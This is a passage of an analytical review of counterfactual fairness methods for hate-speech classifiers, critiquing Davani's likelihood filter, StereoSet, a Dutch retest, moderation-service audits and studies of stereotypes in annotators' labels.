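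In the 2021 paper, they used sentences from the same source and counted a smaller gap as success. They reasoned that a fair model should ignore the counterfactuals of a stereotypical sentence, but they did not explain why they had reversed their expectation. Ignoring a counterfactual in training means the classifier isn't trained to score the two sentences alike, so it gives no reason to expect a smaller gap. And if replacing "Mexicans" with "women" turns hate speech into something else, as they argue, a classifier that gives both versions the same score is wrong about one of them.

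The 2021 reading does make sense for harmless stereotypes. "Asians are good at math" is a stereotype but not hate speech, and the same sentence about another group isn't hate speech either, so the gap should be zero. Such sentences are common in StereoSet. When Nadeem and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on their stereotypes, it rated 59% as positive (a category that included neutral sentences) and 41% as negative. The right gap for the whole set is therefore above zero, but nobody knows how far above. A rise or fall in the gap can't count as success unless we know which swaps should change the classification.

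The worry is that training made the classifier treat groups alike everywhere, including in the pairs that the filter had excluded. When Garg and colleagues paired only harmless comments, the network made the group words nearly interchangeable. Davani's results fit the same pattern. If the filter had protected the differences that matter, the stereotype gap should have fallen less than the template gap. Instead, the stereotype gap fell more in every case, by 66% compared with 56% on Gab, 56% compared with 54% on Stormfront, and 92% compared with 91% in the 2020 experiment.

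Pairing only harmless posts on Gab points the same way. That classifier never had to give equal scores to two versions of a hateful post, yet its stereotype gap fell to 0.76, almost exactly the filter's figure. (Its template gap hardly moved, which is strange, because the templates should resemble the harmless posts at least as much as the stereotypes do.)

This is suggestive, but there are two reasons for caution. First, GPT-2 rarely ranks the original group first, so the filter would probably accept many of the swaps in the stereotype set, and training is designed to close the gaps for accepted swaps. Second, BERT represents a word differently depending on the sentence around it, so it could in principle learn to treat "Muslim" and "Jewish" alike in a sentence about holidays and differently in one about terrorism.

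One could distinguish these explanations by running the filter on the stereotype set and measuring the gap separately for the swaps it accepts and those it rejects. If training closes the gap only for the accepted swaps, the method is selective, but if it closes both gaps equally, the classifier has learned to disregard the group's name in general. The missing control, a classifier trained on every swap, would also help, since it should close the gap on the rejected swaps more than the filtered classifier does.

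Even a large gap on the rejected swaps wouldn't prove that the classifier was right. To prove that, people would need to label both versions of each sentence and check whether the classifier still catches the original insult and lets the harmless version through.

### What is in the stereotype set?

StereoSet was an unreliable basis for this test. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four collections of test sentences, including StereoSet. The title refers to a StereoSet item, filed under race, that begins with someone who likes Norwegian salmon and continues with an exchange student who stars in art shows. From a sample of 100 StereoSet tests, they estimated that only 6% of the single-sentence tests and none of the two-sentence tests were free of problems.

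Those faults hurt Davani's experiment less than the percentages suggest, because many of them concern how a stereotype compares with the "anti-stereotype" next to it, and Davani's team used only the stereotypes. Other faults do affect the experiment. Some of the supposed stereotypes are plain facts, such as one that follows the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan with the remark that most people there are Muslim. If the program replaced "Afghanistan" with "bisexual", the result would be nonsense, which has no correct hate score.

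Blodgett and colleagues also found insults that name one group but draw on a stereotype about a broader one. A sentence calling people in Ethiopia filthy, for example, reflects a prejudice about Africa. It would still be an insult if "African" replaced "Ethiopian", so a classifier should give both versions the same verdict. This contradicts the preprint's assumption that every swap in the set is asymmetric.

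### Figures that don't fit together

In the appendix to the 2021 paper, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe their CTF figures as the average cosine similarity between the classifier's outputs for a sentence and its counterfactuals. This is probably a mistake. Their figures go up to 2.24, but cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) can't exceed 2. They also treat lower figures as fairer, whereas a higher similarity would be fairer. The main text defines CTF as the absolute difference between logits, which could produce all of the figures.

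The masked classifier's gaps are harder to explain. Once the program hides the group term, a sentence and its counterfactuals are identical, so the gap should be zero. The 2020 gaps, 0.05 and 0.08, are close to that. In 2021, however, three of the masked classifier's four gaps exactly match plain BERT's. Masking the terms only during training could explain large gaps, but two separately trained classifiers would be unlikely to match to two decimal places three times. A copying error seems more likely. If so, we can't tell from the 2021 paper whether the filter closes gaps better than masking, its closest competitor in 2020.

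The results also contain two smaller oddities. On Gab, the classifier paired with GloVe neighbours has the same true positive and true negative figures as plain BERT. All 14 F1 scores have the same margin of ±0.2, whereas plain BERT's F1 varied by about three points between runs when Kennedy and colleagues trained it on the same two sources.

The plain classifier's F1 also varies greatly between studies. Davani was first author of two more papers that trained BERT on the Gab corpus, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (with Atari and colleagues) and *Dealing with Disagreements*, both from 2021. The table compares their scores with those from her group's earlier work and from the independent replication by Purohit and colleagues. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT.

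| Study | Plain classifier | F1 on Gab | F1 on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, 2021 counterfactuals paper | BERT | 73.30 | 78.52 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | BERT | 67.91 | 55.44 |
| Purohit and colleagues | BERT | 60.14 | 56.54 |
| *Dealing with Disagreements* | BERT | 57.32 | not tested |
| Jin and colleagues | RoBERTa | 49.60 | 53.74 |
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, 2021 stereotypes paper | BERT | 48.22 | not tested |

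Differences in test data and cut-offs explain some of the variation on Gab. The test set used by Kennedy and colleagues and by Purohit and colleagues was 23% hateful, far more than the corpus as a whole, which makes high precision easier to reach. Jin and colleagues used a different rule to set the cut-off between hateful and harmless. On Stormfront, however, the results of the other three studies are within three points of each other, and the counterfactuals paper's result is more than 20 points higher.

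This could be because Davani's team averaged two F1 scores, one for hateful posts and one for harmless posts, while the other studies seem to calculate F1 for hateful posts alone. F1 is much higher for harmless posts because they are so common. For Kennedy and colleagues' Stormfront classifier, the precision and recall imply an F1 of about 94 on harmless posts, which gives an average of about 75, much closer to 78.52. Davani's team labelled the column "Hate" and didn't say how they calculated it, so this is a guess. If it is right, the 3.5-point gain on Stormfront corresponds to a gain of about six points on hateful posts.

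## What have later studies shown about the method and its assumptions?

The closest retest of the likelihood filter used Dutch posts, and its classifier came to treat groups more alike in harmless sentences but less alike in toxic ones. Most other recent studies use counterfactuals to test classifiers. They either use only sentences where any group fits or assume that swapping the group should never change the classification. Davani later studied the people who label the training posts, because their stereotypes affect what they call hate speech.

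### A retest in Dutch

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, applied the filter to comments from Dutch social media and forums. They drew up their own list of 85 social group terms because a translated American list would not fit Dutch society. Their list includes "Moroccan", for example, but not "Sikh". In their dataset, 2,649 posts contained a listed term.

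They generated counterfactuals for these posts in four ways. The first used Davani's filter, with probabilities computed by GPT-2. The second used a dictionary to replace each term with others from the same social category and part of speech. The other two prompted a large language model to rewrite the post, either with new groups selected by the model or with groups from the list.

They then trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT already adapted to this dataset, on each set of new sentences. Each new sentence apparently kept its original's label. Garg and colleagues found that this kind of augmentation worked less well than logit pairing. The training used no pairing penalty, so the experiment tests the filter's choice of swaps but not Davani's whole method.

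Bauer and colleagues measured fairness by putting all 85 terms into 34 short templates, half of them toxic ("destroy" plus a group) and half harmless ("hug" plus a group). They compared verdicts instead of logits, so a gap of 0.24 should mean that changing the group changed the verdict in about a quarter of the pairs. The table's last column gives the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates.

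| Sentences added in training | Number added | Accuracy | Gap, toxic templates | Gap, harmless templates | Average gap | Largest error-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood filter | 49,104 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary | 20,393 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
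| Language model, from the list | 21,562 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The filter has the smallest average gap and the most even error rates. It also cut the largest difference in flagging rates between groups from 0.38 to 0.06. However, these error and flagging rates add little information beyond the gaps, because Bauer and colleagues seem to have calculated them on the templates. Every group appears in the same template sentences, so the rates could differ only where swapping one group for another changed the classifier's decision.

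All four methods widened the gap on toxic templates. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic counterfactuals introduced new biases. A simpler explanation is that the classifier became less likely to flag posts in general. Before the extra training, it caught 91% of offensive posts and let through 72% of acceptable ones. After training on the filtered sentences, it caught 81% and let through 83%. A classifier that flags nearly everything will flag a threat to "destroy" any group, while one that flags less will miss the threat for some groups.

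The comparison is also harder to interpret because the filter supplied more than twice as many sentences as any other method, and the baseline received none. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data may explain part of the improvement and suggest repeating the test with different amounts of data.

They also report an F1 of 0.79 for the filter and the dictionary but only 0.61 for the two language-model methods, and suggest that the models' sentences added noise. The difference seems to come from how they averaged the scores. The 0.61 is the unweighted average of F1 over the dataset's four labels, while the 0.79 appears to give common labels more weight. The filter's unweighted average is 0.62.

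### Which Dutch swaps did the filter keep?

Many of the sentences that passed the filter were bad Dutch. "Volwassen mensen" (adult people) became "jong mensen", although the grammar requires "jonge", and "a pitiful immigrant" became "a pitiful Turkish". In another sentence, coming out as a woman became coming out as young. Some bad candidates were inevitable because the list had only one form of each adjective and no plural nouns. But GPT-2 should have assigned them low probabilities, and the filter should then have rejected them.

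Bauer and colleagues describe the model only as pre-trained GPT-2. If they used the original version, which was trained almost entirely on English text, it would have been poor at assessing Dutch grammar and even worse at assessing Dutch stereotypes.

The published counts suggest that social categories had little effect on which swaps the filter accepted. Words for gender make up 9% of the term list but 39% of the group terms in the original posts. If the filter had accepted swaps within a category, such as "man" for "woman", more often than other swaps, gender words should have been common among the accepted swaps, but they made up 10%, about what a random choice from the list would give.

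### Should "Moroccans" and "Dutch" get the same verdict?

Bauer and colleagues open with two sentences, "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers". They say a fair classifier should rate both as equally hateful, because they have the same structure and negativity.

Davani's 2021 paper implies instead that the filter should discard the swap if the stereotype applies mainly to one of the groups, as with the demand to deport Mexicans or Canadians. The filter that Bauer and colleagues adopted may therefore exempt their own example of unfairness.

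Bauer and colleagues seem to be right about the verdict for this pair. They quote a definition of hate speech that covers attacks based on national origin, whoever the target is, and both sentences insult everyone of one nationality. An existing stereotype may well make the first sentence more harmful and could justify a higher score for it, but that doesn't make the second harmless. Their experiment can't settle the disagreement, because they chose templates that avoid stereotypes.

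### Rewritten sentences and matched pairs

Replacing one word often leaves other clues to the original group in place. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) instead had LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, rewrite the whole comment, using instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, LaMDA changed "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man" and also changed headscarves to yarmulkes.

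Human raters accepted a rewrite only if it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label and stayed reasonably close in meaning. For comments about Islam, 62.3% of LaMDA's rewrites passed, compared with 84.5% of simple word swaps and 33.0% of sentences made by deleting the group words. On three other topics LaMDA did about as well as word swaps, though the raters checked only 20 swaps per topic. Swapping in "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender athletes to mind, because people rarely use "cisgender" in other contexts.

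The accepted rewrites exposed more bias than the accepted swaps. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, scored the rewritten comments 0.15 lower on average than the originals about Islam, but the swapped comments only 0.08 lower. Most of the swaps replaced Islam with Christianity, so the scores would change little if a classifier reacted to any mention of religion.

Fryer and colleagues avoided most asymmetric counterfactuals by using only comments that at most 10% of annotators had called toxic. They also asked people directly whether the label stayed the same, which was the right question, although the raters were three of the Fryer paper's authors. Davani's filter is meant to infer the answer from probability.

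In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used simple swaps on a much larger scale. In 2024 they audited five commercial moderation services, two from Google (including Perspective) and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They manually matched 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding majority, then tested 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from real posts.

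They subtracted the marginalised version's score from the majority version's, so their measure also shows which group fares worse. "Gay" averaged −0.24, meaning that sentences scored 0.24 higher with "gay" than with its majority counterpart. The average for LGBTQ+ terms as a whole was −0.05. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. In most tests, terms for Latino people scored slightly lower than terms for white people.

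Hartmann and colleagues recognised the problem of asymmetric pairs, so they chose neutral terms and mostly short, explicit sentences, and reported toxic and harmless sentences separately. This works for the templates but less well for the real posts. Annotators had labelled 85% of the posts containing the chosen terms as hate speech, so a difference in scores there isn't necessarily bias.

### Large language models as classifiers

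Recent studies apply the same tests to language models prompted to classify posts. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared BERT with models including Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They measured how much the score for each news-site comment changed when they altered the race, gender or religion mentioned in it.

Asking Qwen3-4B to be fair reduced the average change from 2.55 to 2.02 points out of 100 for race and from 3.32 to 1.71 for religion, without lowering accuracy. However, the differences in accuracy between religions grew slightly, from 17.4 to 19.3 points.

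The BERT results show the conflict between CTF and equality of odds more clearly. Training BERT on swapped copies of the comments cut the average change for race from 3.17 to 0.50. But it also raised the difference in wrongful flagging between comments about Black and white people from 0.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and the difference in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5. For religion, both kinds of difference shrank.

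Wang and colleagues excluded comments with slurs. They counted any change in score for the remaining comments as unfair, even for toxic comments, where some changes may have been correct.

In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the same assumption about implicit hate speech, even though it often depends on stereotypes and so should contain many asymmetric pairs. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, both old models by 2026, score sentences with different groups inserted. If the scores varied too much, a second prompt told the model to judge the sentence regardless of the group and keep all scores within 0.02 of one another.

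The variance of the scores fell, on one dataset from between 0.11 and 0.12 with GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 0.00007 in most set-ups. But the prompt also told the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn so that they would not be identical, and the variance of those three numbers is 0.000067. The final figure therefore mainly shows that the model followed this instruction.

Ren and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and their test contained no harmless sentences, so the equal scores could all be wrong. In their illustration, the score for a sentence about Black people falls from 0.88 to 0.72 to match the scores for other groups. If that sentence is an insult that draws on a stereotype, lowering its score causes the loss of protection that Davani's filter was meant to prevent.

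### Stereotypes in the labels

All of these methods compare a classifier's scores with one another. In later work, Davani examines whether the labels a classifier learns from are fair. In an interview for *USC Student Develops AI Tools To Tackle Hate Speech, Hate Crimes* (Dawson, 2020), she called existing data "the result of biases that already exist in our society". She doubted that machine learning could find those biases on its own and thought researchers first had to identify them in society.

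In 2023, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues reported three studies of how classifiers learn social stereotypes, in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*. They used a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth (how friendly they seem) and competence (how capable they seem).

For the first study, they recruited a sample of US adults balanced by age, ethnicity, gender and politics, and kept the 857 who passed checks on their understanding of the task. Participants rated eight groups, including Muslims, women and liberals, from 1 to 8 on three traits that measured warmth, such as friendliness, and on intelligence, which measured competence. Participants then labelled 56 posts from Gab, seven about each group, on which the corpus's original annotators had disagreed.

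People labelled 3.0% more posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave the group. This effect is small, adding up to about 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. Competence had a stronger link with disagreement, as each extra point went with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. However, the printed formula for disagreement counts agreements, presumably by mistake. If the calculation did the same, the disagreement result would be reversed. Warmth had no significant effect on labelling or disagreement.

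Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook attacks on groups they consider less competent. Their study shows a correlation, and people who rate a group as unintelligent may differ in other ways from those who don't. The posts were also deliberately borderline, and stereotypes probably matter less when hate speech is obvious.

The second study examined the labels in the full Gab Hate Corpus, which Davani had used to train her counterfactual classifiers. This time the researchers estimated each group's stereotype from how closely its name was associated with words for warmth and competence in ordinary text. Annotators again disagreed more about posts on groups stereotyped as less competent, but they labelled those posts as hate speech more often, the opposite of the first study's result.

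The corpus's annotators were trained psychology students, mostly young and liberal, who may have been especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Alternatively, Gab users may attack those groups more, in which case the labels could be correct. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

For the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts named groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. For BERT, each extra point of stereotyped competence was associated with 20.3% fewer false positives, and each extra point of warmth with 8.4% fewer. If these are points on the 1-to-8 scale in the paper's appendix, all the groups lie within one point of each other, so the differences between actual groups would be smaller than these percentages. The results for missed hate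 speech were inconsistent, as BERT missed more of it when the group was stereotyped as incompetent and RoBERTa missed less.

### Why equal scores don't correct biased labels

Suppose the training data contain the same insult 100 times about each of two groups, and annotators labelled it hate speech 70 times for the first group and 30 times for the second. Ordinary training would push the two scores towards 0.7 and 0.3. Strong logit pairing would bring both close to 0.5, the single score that best fits all 200 labels, and so nearly close the gap. But if the insult is always hate speech, both scores should be near 1, so pairing would have spread the annotators' errors evenly across the groups without removing them.

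Testing wouldn't reveal the problem either, because F1 measures how well the model agrees with the same annotators. If the likelihood filter leaves a post without counterfactuals, the model's score for that post is trained only to match the annotators' label.

Davani responded by studying the annotators themselves. She defended her thesis, "Integrating Annotator Biases into Modeling Subjective Language Classification Tasks", in 2022. By then she had also worked on classifiers that predict each annotator's judgment separately instead of learning only the majority vote.

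The 2023 article recommends this approach, along with recruiting annotators from more varied backgrounds. Variety probably helps keep one group's views from dominating, but it doesn't remove stereotypes. The 857 participants were far more varied than the students who labelled the Gab corpus, but their labels still depended on how competent they thought each group was.
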